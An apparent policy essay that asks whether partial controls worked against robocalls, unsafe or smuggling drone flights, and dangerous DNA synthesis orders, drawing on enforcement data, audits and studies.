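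Honeypots avoid both problems, since nobody has to file a report and the researchers control the phone numbers. Prasad and colleagues received just over 10 million calls between April 2019 and May 2024 and estimate that the volume fell by 25–50%, but they could not attribute the fall to any single cause. Honeypots may be flawed too, because robocallers may learn which numbers are traps. In *Robocalls*, Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) found that call volume at their honeypot sometimes fell to a tenth of its earlier level after it began answering with a warning about recording.

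YouMail's figures that count only unwanted calls are the most discouraging. Scam and telemarketing calls totaled about 2.3 billion in August 2021. Altwlkany and colleagues cite an average of 2.56 billion a month for 2025 from US PIRG, a consumer group, and this figure appears to cover the same two categories. PIRG said the average was the highest in six years and 15.6% above that of 2024.

Unwanted calls probably increased in 2025, since complaints and call estimates both point to a rise. The evidence for earlier years is mixed, but the honeypot and the complaints together make a moderate fall more likely than not. Robocalls of all kinds were 18% lower in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Robocalls fell sharply in January, but billions still reached U.S. consumers* (2026).

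### The car-warranty calls

The FCC traced more than 8 billion robocalls about extended car warranties, dating back to at least 2018, to a network run by two Californians, Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones. In the first three months of 2021, the network placed about 5.2 billion calls to more than 500 million phone numbers, using over a million caller IDs.

Both men were under lifetime bans on telemarketing after lawsuits by the FTC and the state of Texas, according to the FCC (2023). They worked through at least ten companies, with partners in Panama and Hungary and directors who did little but sign papers. Cox told the FCC that he had sold his 90% stake in one of the companies to two associates for a dollar. Tracebacks had been leading investigators to the network's companies since 2019.

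In early July 2022 the FCC sent cease-and-desist letters to eight carriers over auto warranty scam calls and told all other carriers they could cut the calls off. The eight did not respond, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Orders Carriers to Stop Auto Warranty Scam Traffic*. On 21 July the FCC ordered every American carrier to stop carrying the network's traffic. Ohio's attorney general sued Cox, Jones and 20 others the same month.

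Warranty calls fell by 80% within weeks, according to YouMail figures reported by Fortune (2022). The FCC later put the fall at 99%, and both figures may be right. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, said calls from Cox and Jones were "down to near zero", while other warranty callers were still making perhaps 500,000 to a million, according to Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction In Auto Warranty Scam*. If he meant calls per day, warranty calls had fallen 80–90% from the June level of about 5 million a day. The FCC's figure would make sense if it covered only the Cox and Jones calls or measured the fall from an earlier peak.

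Other companies that sell call protection saw a similar drop. Hiya received more than 25,000 reports of warranty scams a day in September 2021 and fewer than 2,000 a day a year later. Robokiller (2022) estimated nearly a billion warranty calls in the two months before the FCC acted, then 7 million in September and 12 million in October. The companies' estimates of the starting level differ widely, but they all show a steep decline.

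The order to block the calls was not the only cause of the decline. YouMail's figures, in The National Interest's *Is the Government Winning Its War Against Robocalls?*, show warranty calls falling from nearly 30 million a day before November 2021 to about 5 million by June 2022, before the FCC had sent any letters. YouMail attributed this to industry-wide efforts. It also noticed that the calls seemed to have stopped by 18 July, three days before the order to all carriers. Most likely, carriers had been restricting the robocall network for months, and the letters, the permission to block and the lawsuit then shut it down. All of these measures except the lawsuit worked through the carriers.

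The fine was the last measure against the car warranty robocalls and probably had the least effect. In August 2023 the FCC imposed a penalty of $299,997,000, its largest ever, calculated at $9,000 for each of 33,333 verified calls. The FCC cannot collect such fines itself. In *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2023), Rosenworcel said the agency would refer the case to the Justice Department and asked Congress for the power to go to court. The previous record, a $225 million fine for another robocall scheme, was still unpaid when the FCC proposed this one, according to EPIC's *FCC Proposes $300 Million Fine for Car Warranties Robocall Scam*.

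### Did other scams fill the gap?

Total robocalls rose immediately after the warranty calls stopped. Americans received just under 4.5 billion in August 2022, 17.4% more than in July and the most in any month since March 2021, according to YouMail's *U.S. Phones Received Just Under 4.5 Billion Robocalls in August* (2022). Some of the increase came from reminders that people want, but telemarketing calls rose by 32% and scam calls by 8%, The Capitolist reported.

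A one-month rise could be seasonal, so comparing August 2022 with August 2021 is fairer. Scam and telemarketing calls totaled about 2.3 billion in each of those months. Between them, a campaign that had been making up to 30 million calls a day, or about 900 million a month, nearly disappeared. Either other callers replaced nearly all of those calls, or unwanted calls would have risen sharply without the crackdown.

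The figures can't show whether the new scams replaced the warranty calls or arose independently. Some had their own causes. In October 2022, Quilici pointed to callers exploiting President Biden's plan to forgive $10,000 of student debt, and to false threats from callers posing as utility companies, in WCCB Charlotte's *What The Tech* (2022). The student-loan scams would have appeared that autumn regardless of what happened to Cox and Jones. But the call centres, rented numbers and careless carriers that the warranty sellers relied on were also available to people running other scams.

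Warranty calls were the FCC's top robocall complaint in 2020 and 2021, but by fiscal 2025 they were only sixth on the FTC's list of topics, well behind debt reduction.

### American rules or American conditions?

The United States has some of the world's most elaborate robocall rules and one of the worst robocall problems. Altwlkany and colleagues, who work for the communications company Infobip, monitored about 12,000 American phone numbers and 102,000 numbers in other countries between June 2025 and February 2026, with two breaks. Each available American number received 692.6 calls on average, compared with 4.25 for each foreign number.

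Altwlkany and colleagues call STIR/SHAKEN ineffective, but their study does not test the effect of any rule, so a ratio of more than 160 to one does not show that American rules don't work. The United States passed these laws because it already had a problem with unwanted calls. A comparison with a similar country under similar rules would help. Canada required STIR/SHAKEN from November 2021 and received far fewer calls in this study, 33,373 in all, but a rate can't be calculated without the number of Canadian lines.

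The ratio may be somewhat inflated. The American calls went to about 240,000 numbers, twenty times as many as were available on an average day, so numbers must have entered and left the honeypot quickly. A number that recently belonged to someone else gets calls meant for that person. Fewer than one in ten of the foreign numbers received any calls that the researchers kept for analysis, and those that did received slightly more each than the American numbers.

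Even so, no plausible correction would remove a gap that large, and it is easier to explain by the conditions callers face than by the rules. American calls are very cheap, and callers pay nothing for unanswered ones. Many small carriers compete for traffic, and callers can reach most of a large, wealthy population in one language. These conditions make robocalling profitable, and the consent rules did not change them.

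Other countries have tried controls at the same point in the network. Since November 2025, Italian carriers have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day that come from abroad but display an Italian number. China reports intercepting billions of fraudulent calls. Neither figure measures how many still get through.

### Texts and artificial voices

Fraudsters can switch to text messages when phone calls become harder. In 2025 phone calls were the third most common way fraudsters reached people who reported to the FTC, behind texts and email, and accounted for 17% of reports. Nobody has shown that robocall rules caused fraudsters to move from calls to texts, and texting would have attracted them anyway. Victims reached by phone reported a median loss of $1,835, compared with $1,000 for those reached by text. Reported losses to phone fraud totaled $1.1 billion that year.

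AI could make the calls more persuasive. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it. The FCC fined him $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, had given them an A grade and paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

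The FCC issued its ruling on AI voices less than three weeks after those calls. It confirmed that the 1991 act covers cloned and synthetic voices, which companies may still use with the customer's consent. There is no count of AI-voiced calls from before and after the ruling, so its effect on abuse is unknown. But robocall complaints rose in fiscal 2025, so the ruling can't have been a dramatic success.

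Enforcement may also get harder. Some robocalls already wait for an answer before continuing, which stops a silent honeypot from recording the pitch, and Prasad and colleagues expect generative AI to speed up this trend. They identify a campaign by finding nearly identical recordings, which would not work if software improvised every conversation. *RoboKA* (2026) introduces a detector for this kind of call, along with a test set of robocalls that use altered scripts, emotional pressure and cloned voices.

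### The verdict on robocalls

The inevitability argument held up in part. Unwanted calls probably fell for a few years after 2021, but nobody can say how much the rules contributed, and the number rose again in 2025. Consent rules and the do-not-call list restrain companies that worry about lawsuits, but do little about callers who hide behind foreign companies and rented numbers. They don't fully restrain lawful businesses either, since debt collectors and large firms use many of the same techniques, as Techdirt complained.

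Action through carriers worked much better where it was used. Like the complaints to card networks about sellers of counterfeit software, it targeted a service that determined abusers could not easily replace, and it left ordinary calls alone. The inevitability argument failed for the car-warranty network taken by itself. But it took about three years to get from the first tracebacks to the order to block the calls, and there is no good evidence that people got fewer calls afterward.

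No country has banned automatic dialling, so these rules can't be compared with a ban. The closest American examples are the lifetime telemarketing bans on Cox and Jones, whose network went on to make billions of calls until carriers stopped connecting them.

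## Did drone rules curb dangerous and illegal flights?

Robocall rules worked best where phone carriers refused to connect calls. Small drones have no equivalent of a carrier, since a pilot can launch from a field or a car park without any company's approval. Opponents of regulation made a similar point in 2015, when the United States began to register small drones.

### The objection to registration

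The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, estimated that hobbyists flew 200,000 small drones in 2014 and would buy 1.6 million in 2015. It received 238 reports of potentially unsafe flights in 2014, and the number was rising. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) required owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms) to give their name and address, pay $5 and mark each drone with a registration number. Owners who failed to register could face a civil penalty of up to $27,500 or, in criminal cases, up to three years in prison.

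Many people who commented on the registration plan replied that "bad actors" would not register. Some, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, added that nobody on the ground could read the number on a drone in flight. Jason Snead, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, asked in *The Government's Rushed Drone Registry Will Be Ineffective and Unenforceable* (2015) what pilot who meant to fly over a runway would put his name in a government database. He conceded that the registry might catch some negligent pilots, but only "on the margins". The Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association, complained that the burden was unjustified because nobody had linked its members to the incidents (Claims Journal, 2015).

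These critics were not making the full inevitability argument, because they didn't want a ban on drones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute thought drones probably posed little danger compared with birds. Some commenters wanted stricter partial controls, such as software to keep drones out of restricted areas or a radio signal giving the owner's details.

The FAA and Snead were mostly worried about different pilots. Registration was never likely to stop smugglers, but the FAA expected much of the danger to come from newcomers who knew nothing about airspace, so it made owners read a summary of the safety rules before they could finish registering. A registration number on the drone would also help police trace one that crashed. When a drone came down on the White House lawn in 2015, the authorities learned whose it was because the operator came forward.

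### Whom each control can reach

Drone pilots in the United States generally have to stay below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and get permission to fly in the controlled airspace around airports. An automated system can often grant that permission immediately. These limits apply to everyone but mainly restrain people who know about them and care about following them.

No-fly software, also called geofencing, works on people who have never read the rules. The drone compares its position with a map and will not take off in or enter a forbidden area. The FAA never required it. DJI, a Chinese company that sells more than half of the commercial drones in the United States, began adding it voluntarily in 2013. One manufacturer could therefore restrain most careless pilots without help from the police, but not people who flew other makes or built their own.

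The newest control, Remote ID, makes a drone broadcast its identity, position, altitude and speed by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to nearby receivers, including phones. Drones with built-in Remote ID also broadcast the pilot's position, while add-on modules broadcast the take-off point instead. *Drones* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes Remote ID as a "digital license plate". It resembles caller ID authentication, except that phone carriers can block unsigned calls, while nobody can automatically block a drone that broadcasts nothing.

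### Twelve years of sightings

The FAA collects drone sightings reported by pilots, police and the public. The first three rows below come from the FAA's registration rule, Claims Journal (2016) and Bloomberg (2017). The rest come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*.

| Period | Reports | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 238 | 20 |
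| 2015 | about 1,200 | 100 |
| February–September 2016 | 1,274 | 159 |
| October–December 2019 | 382 | 127 |
| October–December 2025 | 304 | 101 |
| July 2025–June 2026 | 1,757 | 146 |

Reports rose steeply until 2016 and have stayed in roughly the same range since. The monthly number drifted down from November 2019 to December 2024, but too slightly to distinguish from chance. The near-doubling in Magill's headline is mostly seasonal, because people fly more in warm weather. There were 601 reports from April to June 2026, compared with 617 a year earlier.

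A flat number of reports would be good news if the number of drones had grown a lot, which it probably has, but estimates of the fleet differ enough to leave it unclear whether reports per drone fell or rose. The FAA's estimates for the end of 2022, quoted by the GAO, add up to about 2.4 million drones. An Associated Press analysis, carried by the West Kentucky Star, cites an FAA estimate of more than a million. In 2014 there were about 1.2 reports per 1,000 drones. The latest year's rate would be about 0.7 per 1,000 with the larger fleet, a big improvement, but up to 1.8 with the smaller one.

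The reports are weak evidence. According to DroneLife (2020), Jonathan Rupprecht, a lawyer who specialises in drones, pointed out that the FAA does not remove lawful flights from the list, although it has approved thousands of flights near airports. According to Rupprecht Law, the Academy of Model Aeronautics found that some reports described police drones or balloons, and that only 3.4% of those released in February 2017 mentioned a near miss. The association had an interest in playing down the danger, but the FAA's investigations also gave reasons to doubt the reports. By early 2017 it had not verified any collision between a drone and an aircraft, and every case it had finished investigating involved a bird or some other object.

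Pilots still report drones that nobody can find. In June 2026 a JetBlue crew approaching Kennedy airport in New York reported hitting one at about 3,000 feet, but inspectors found no damage to the plane. Real danger can also go unreported, since a pilot landing at high speed may never notice a small drone. The Associated Press found that drones accounted for 122 of the 240 near misses reported over a decade at the 30 busiest American airports. That figure is more worrying, though it also depends on what pilots thought they saw.

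Collisions have happened, including one in September 2017, when a hobby drone hit an army helicopter near New York. Investigators traced the owner from a recovered part and the manufacturer's sales records. He had flown the drone well out of his sight and did not know about the temporary flight restrictions in the area. The FAA's rules were meant for pilots like him, but they did not prevent the flight.

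### Gatwick and the prisons

On 19 December 2018, staff at London's Gatwick airport reported drones near the runway. The airport stopped flights for most of the next 33 hours, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. That summer, Britain had made it illegal to fly a drone within a kilometre of an airport. Sussex Police collected 129 reports of drone activity and considered 109 of them credible, but nobody produced a confirmed photograph. The police arrested a couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000 in a legal settlement. The police closed the case after nine months without identifying a culprit.

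The Gatwick closure may show that a determined pilot can shut an airport despite the law, as people often claim, but it's also possible that most or all of the drone sightings were mistaken. A Danish investigation similarly found no proof that drones had caused the closure of Copenhagen's airport in September 2025. Britain extended its no-fly zones after Gatwick and began registering drone operators in November 2019. It has had no closure on that scale since, but one uncertain event is too little evidence to judge whether the rules made a difference.

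Prisons provide better evidence, because officers find the smuggled packages. In England and Wales, drone incidents at prisons rose more than eightfold between 2019 and 2023. From January 2024 the government banned drone flights within 400 metres of closed prisons, with fines of up to £2,500. Smuggling could also bring a sentence of up to ten years. The prison service then recorded 1,712 incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before. The chief inspector of prisons warned that the authorities had in effect given up the airspace over two high-security jails to organised crime.

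The recorded count grew more slowly after the ban, and better detection may have inflated it. But there is no sign that the ban reduced deliveries, and little reason to expect that it would. Someone who already risks ten years for carrying drugs is unlikely to be deterred by a fine for flying too close to a prison. Gangs have customers inside, and the profits are large enough that they can afford to lose a drone.

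American prosecutors have gone after the gangs. In 2024 a Georgia investigation called Operation Skyhawk led to the arrest of 150 people, including eight prison employees, and the seizure of 87 drones. As with the encrypted phone networks, the arrests don't show whether drone smuggling into prisons declined.

### When DJI removed its no-fly software

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its mandatory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. The company argued that the FAA had never asked manufacturers to enforce the rules, that pilots should be responsible for their own flights, and that Remote ID now gave the authorities a way to find offenders. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected, citing substantial evidence that the software had improved safety.

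Four days earlier, a drone had punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane working on the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The plane landed safely but was out of service for several days. According to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year*, the drone's operator agreed to plead guilty to unsafe operation and pay more than $65,000. His lawyers said that he had relied on DJI's no-fly software and that it had failed.

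DJI's change is the closest thing this field has to an experiment, because it removed one control while most others stayed in place. Sightings rose 26%, from 327 in the first quarter of 2024 to 411 in the first quarter of 2025, according to press counts of FAA files. The rise is consistent with the software having held people back, but it also followed a public panic about mysterious lights over New Jersey, during which the FBI received about 5,000 tips and thought roughly 100 worth pursuing. In the first quarter of 2026, with the software still gone, the count was 320.

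Removing the software apparently didn't permanently raise the number of sightings, as it should have if the software had been preventing a large share of flights near airports. The warnings may prevent most of the same flights, since many pilots only need to be told where they are. A modest effect could easily go undetected in such poor data, and a rare collision with an airliner would matter far more than any change in the number of sightings.

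### Who enforces the rules?

In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the requirement that hobbyists register their drones, because Congress had barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement that December. There seems to be no official figure for how many owners comply. The FAA cannot simply compare registrations with its estimates of the fleet, because it bases those estimates on registrations.

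Remote ID had a slow start too. Manufacturers had to build it into new drones from September 2022, and pilots had to use it from September 2023. The FAA then acknowledged that many pilots would find it difficult or impossible to comply in time, and allowed for leniency until March 2024. In an audit published three months later, the GAO found that the state, local and tribal police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had given them no guidance on using it.

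An officer who picked up a drone's signal could see its identity number but not the owner's name. To get the name, the officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling by air. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, which all seven law enforcement agencies that discussed this with the GAO said was too slow. The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were each building part of a system to give police the names immediately, but they had no joint plan or timetable. The GAO chose whom to interview and doesn't claim that they represent every police force, but the delays came from the system itself. An earlier GAO review found that some police agencies did not know what to tell the FAA about a drone incident or how to respond to one.

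Penalties have been rare. The FAA announced in 2024 that it had proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people for flights between October 2022 and June 2024. It receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports every month, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*, so it would have received over 2,000 over that period. Many of those reports would not have led to an offender, but a careless pilot still had little reason to fear being caught.

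### Drones in war

Civil drone rules do not constrain armies or insurgent groups. In 2016 and 2017 Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped small bombs from commercial drones, and an American commander described a day when about 70 drones were in the air. DJI responded by extending its no-fly software to parts of Iraq and Syria. In April 2022 it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, but both armies kept using its drones.

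Governments have also tried to restrict drone parts. Western countries banned exports to Russia of electronics it needs for weapons, and from September 2023 China required licences to export certain drone engines, cameras and radio equipment. Vladimir Putin said that Russia made about 140,000 drones in 2023 and over 1.5 million in 2024. Even if he exaggerated, the controls did not stop a huge expansion, though they may have made it slower and more expensive. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10% below pre-sanctions levels.

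Restrictions on parts can hurt a lawful company more than an army. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which cut it off from its battery supplier. For months, Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone. The company was vulnerable because it depended on a single source and could not hide what it was buying.

### Bringing drones down

If a pilot ignores the rules, the authorities can still try to stop the drone. American law long reserved that power for a few federal agencies, partly because a drone is legally an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a crime. In 2024 the GAO recommended that Congress consider changing the law on using counter-drone technology at airports. In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence bill. It lets state and local police and prison agencies disable or seize threatening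 drones once their officers have federal training.

This power doesn't depend on the pilot's cooperation, so it could work against smugglers where registration and no-fly zones do not. It is also dangerous because false alarms are common. In February 2026 the FAA briefly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, after border officials reportedly fired an anti-drone laser at what turned out to be a party balloon. It is too early to tell whether the new powers have reduced prison deliveries or flights near airports.

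### Do the limits on foreign drones amount to a ban?

On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. New models on that list cannot get the radio approval required to import or sell them. The FCC (2025) cited the risk of attacks, surveillance and data theft, as well as the damage that dependence on imports does to American manufacturers.

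Shops could keep selling models the FCC had already approved, and owners could keep flying them. In January the FCC (2026) also exempted drones on a Pentagon-cleared list and products with enough American content. In June it let in new Chinese toy drones, which the Pentagon had judged "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" (Shepardson, 2026).

In July 2026 the FCC proposed going further by stopping imports and marketing of approved equipment from nine companies, though people could still fly what they own (sUAS News, *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). A few days later it tentatively decided to bar some foreign "military-grade" drones, including those that can fly in swarms, and extended the existing exemptions to January 2028 (*US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones*, 2026). Under the proposals, DJI models with thermal cameras or laser scanners could lose their approval (Popa,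 *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, 2026). Farmers, surveyors and fire departments use such equipment. DJI has been challenging the original listing in court since February. In late August, models that already had approval could still enter the country (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026).

This measure restricts where new drone models come from, but Americans may still make, buy and fly drones. That makes it a partial control rather than a ban, though it is severe for anyone who relies on DJI. It also does little about the abuses that led to registration, because an American-made drone is as dangerous over a runway as a Chinese one and as able to carry drugs into a prison.

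### Two verdicts on drones

The evidence is too weak to judge the inevitability argument for careless flights near airports. The stable number of reports suggests that drones have become common without the surge in danger that the FAA feared in 2015. But most of the reports are unconfirmed, the size of the fleet is uncertain, and enforcement has been too limited to test the rules fully. If the rules do work, they cost hobbyists little, since registration is $5 every three years.

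The inevitability argument held for drone deliveries into English and Welsh prisons, at least until March 2025. No-fly zones and heavy sentences had not visibly reduced them. Snead was right about the people making these deliveries, although he was writing about a different rule. This conclusion could change if prisons use nets, stronger windows and equipment that stops drones, which are also partial controls.

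A few countries come close to banning private drones. Morocco, for instance, has required official authorisation to import or fly them since 2015. There are no good figures on dangerous flights there to compare with the American or British ones. A ban would also have to stop the same smugglers.

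## Does screening DNA orders keep dangerous sequences from the wrong buyers?

Most biologists who want a particular gene have to order it from a company. They enter its sequence, a string of the four chemical letters that make up DNA, on a website, and the company mails them the finished molecule. Researchers use these molecules to develop vaccines, gene therapies and diagnostic tests. A virus's genome is also a string of letters, so the same service could supply part of a dangerous virus.

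Before it ships an order, the company compares the requested DNA with lists of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. A match does not always end the order, since people developing a vaccine against a virus often need its genes. An expert reviews the match, then accepts the order, asks the customer for more information, or refuses. A company that remains suspicious can tell the police.

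Few purchases reveal as much about the buyer as an order for synthetic DNA. Nobody can tell what a customer plans from an order for pipettes, for example. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a comparison of more than 200 possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, in which none looked as promising as synthetic DNA. The guide's writers work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, including screening software, so they have a stake in that conclusion.

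### From a voluntary protocol to a condition of grants

In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of them, Dr Wimmer, called the work a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons without having the natural virus. The price of that kind of DNA has since fallen by more than 99%. In 2006 a Guardian reporter invented a company and had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The fragment was less than a two-thousandth of the genome, and he had consulted scientists to make it as harmless as possible.

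Some companies were already screening by then, and the story gave the rest a reason to worry about their reputations. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace what followed in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheap, fully automatic check against a fixed list, while a group of German firms wanted experts to review the matches. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Backers of the automatic check withdrew it within months, after critics said it was weaker than the screening many firms already did. That November five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to screen orders and customers, have experts review the matches, and keep records for eight years.

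The US health department published its own voluntary guidance in 2010, concentrating on pathogens and toxins that American law already regulated. Officials saw little sense in restricting the DNA of an organism that people could lawfully ship whole, and scientists could not then reliably predict from a sequence whether it would be harmful. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the guidance as cheap and adaptable but argued against anything stricter. A review five years later found that companies were widely following the guidance.

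The 2023 revision of the guidance covered more people. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the health department's summary, says that customers and resellers as well as manufacturers should verify whoever receives a sequence of concern and record the transfer. The revised guidance also asked makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, to check sequences and customers.

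All of this was still advice. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government fund only researchers who bought DNA from companies that screened orders. The White House adopted the idea in April 2024, in a framework that let companies vouch for their own screening. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Officials issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

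Even an uncertain rule had some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American grants. This is one company's account, but it shows how a large buyer can change the behaviour of sellers it does not regulate.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Place | Measure | Status | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
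| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Phasing in, full force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
| United States | Senate and House bills | Not passed | All suppliers selling to US customers, under the Senate bill |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
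| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Published | Nobody, as it is voluntary |

The new American policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes the conditions in its commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must verify customers and screen every order above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Flagged orders go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

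The policy does not cover researchers who take no federal money, who do an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a later president could revise the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports reactions gathered by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers.

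Congress could close the gap by passing a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, and would also require audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

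Industry helped defeat key escrow in the 1990s, but DNA makers are asking for regulation. They have a commercial reason to, because companies that screen lose business to competitors that skip the expense, and a rule for everyone would end that disadvantage. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also warn that large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a badly written rule might protect the large ones from competition.

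The EU proposal goes further than current American policy because it would apply no matter who funds the research. National governments would audit companies and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide revenue. IFP notes that Britain made mandatory screening a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy, but Mehta and Hopkins's October 2026 survey lists only Britain's voluntary guidance. A New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms. China, home to about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA, has no national screening policy, though two of its large manufacturers belong to the IGSC.

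### Can a determined group get round screening?

The inevitability argument has good support here. Some companies do not screen orders. Benchtop machines may let buyers make DNA without going through a company, and a determined enough group may be able to obtain a pathogen without ordering any DNA. On this view, screening inconveniences honest scientists without reducing the real danger.

No measure in force requires every company to screen, and many don't because they have little financial incentive. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so each company thinks its own risk is small. If something did go wrong, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to its maker unless the company had kept records. The company therefore pays for screening while others get the benefit. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened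 and the smaller ones did so inconsistently. The share of orders screened is therefore probably higher than the share of companies that screen, but a malicious buyer can choose a company that doesn't.

The main reply is that there are few companies to regulate. IFP counts roughly 200 that make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. That is many more than the three banks that handled most payments for spam-advertised goods, but far fewer than the thousand or so carriers in the American phone network. American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins think rules on selling to them could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

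The number of companies that screen orders doesn't measure how well they screen. Independent tests, some unpublished for security reasons, have found gaps. In 2025 researchers reported that AI-designed sequences could get past screening software, and its makers repaired it.

Benchtop machines are a harder problem because the check has to work inside the customer's building. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. As with the filter proposed for 3D printers, it is unclear whether an owner could remove this check. Regulators are in a better position than they are with 3D printers because few laboratories own benchtop machines so far. IFP argues that manufacturers can build in controls now far more easily than they could add them to thousands of machines later. But Gronvall pointed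 out that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those already in laboratories but doesn't require them to. IFP found nobody in the world working full-time on securing these devices.

Gronvall also worries that the focus on synthetic DNA neglects other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. IFP answers that almost every way to engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic uses synthetic DNA. They disagree less than this suggests, because IFP considers controls on collections of live pathogens comparably important, and Gronvall considers screening necessary. Screening would hardly affect a government with its own laboratories, and neither side disputes that it covers only some of the ways to obtain or alter a pathogen.

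Lack of skill is a separate obstacle to making a virus. In 2010 sceptics of the threat argued that the work depends on practical know-how that people can't look up, so cheap DNA changed little. If they were right, screening guards against people who would have failed anyway. AI could weaken that obstacle, and screening matters more as more people acquire the skill. In a randomised trial that Sentinel Bio helped fund, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially help them with the whole set of tasks needed to make a virus, but the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and models have improved considerably since.

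Screening also creates a record of who ordered what, which gives investigators a starting point before or after an attack. A group whose order is refused loses time and risks attention as it looks for another supplier. IFP presents the whole policy as a way to gain time to deploy vaccines and other defences, which will take years. Gronvall wants governments to spend more on such defences and on preparing hospitals.

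### What does it cost lawful buyers?

Checking the sequence is cheap, and companies can use free software. Checking the customer costs more, because someone has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. In one study that IFP cites, the customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so repeating the check for every order would add between 7% and 20% to the price with a human reviewer and less than 2% with AI assistance. The actual added cost should be lower, since a company need not investigate a regular customer every time.

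The cost of false alarms is harder to estimate. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, and short sequences are especially likely to match something by chance. In 2008 companies were already complaining of frequent false positives, each of which took up an expert's time while the price of DNA was falling. Newer tools aim to produce fewer, but there is no agreed public figure for how many lawful orders screening delays. Companies have also used different lists, because no government had specified in enough detail which sequences to flag. A voluntary consortium has classified more than 1.1 million sequences, and under the new American policy NIST will maintain an official list.

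Customers also worry about secrecy, since an order can reveal a drug company's plans. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares orders with its list of dangerous sequences in encrypted form. This protects the customer's design and prevents anyone from reading the list.

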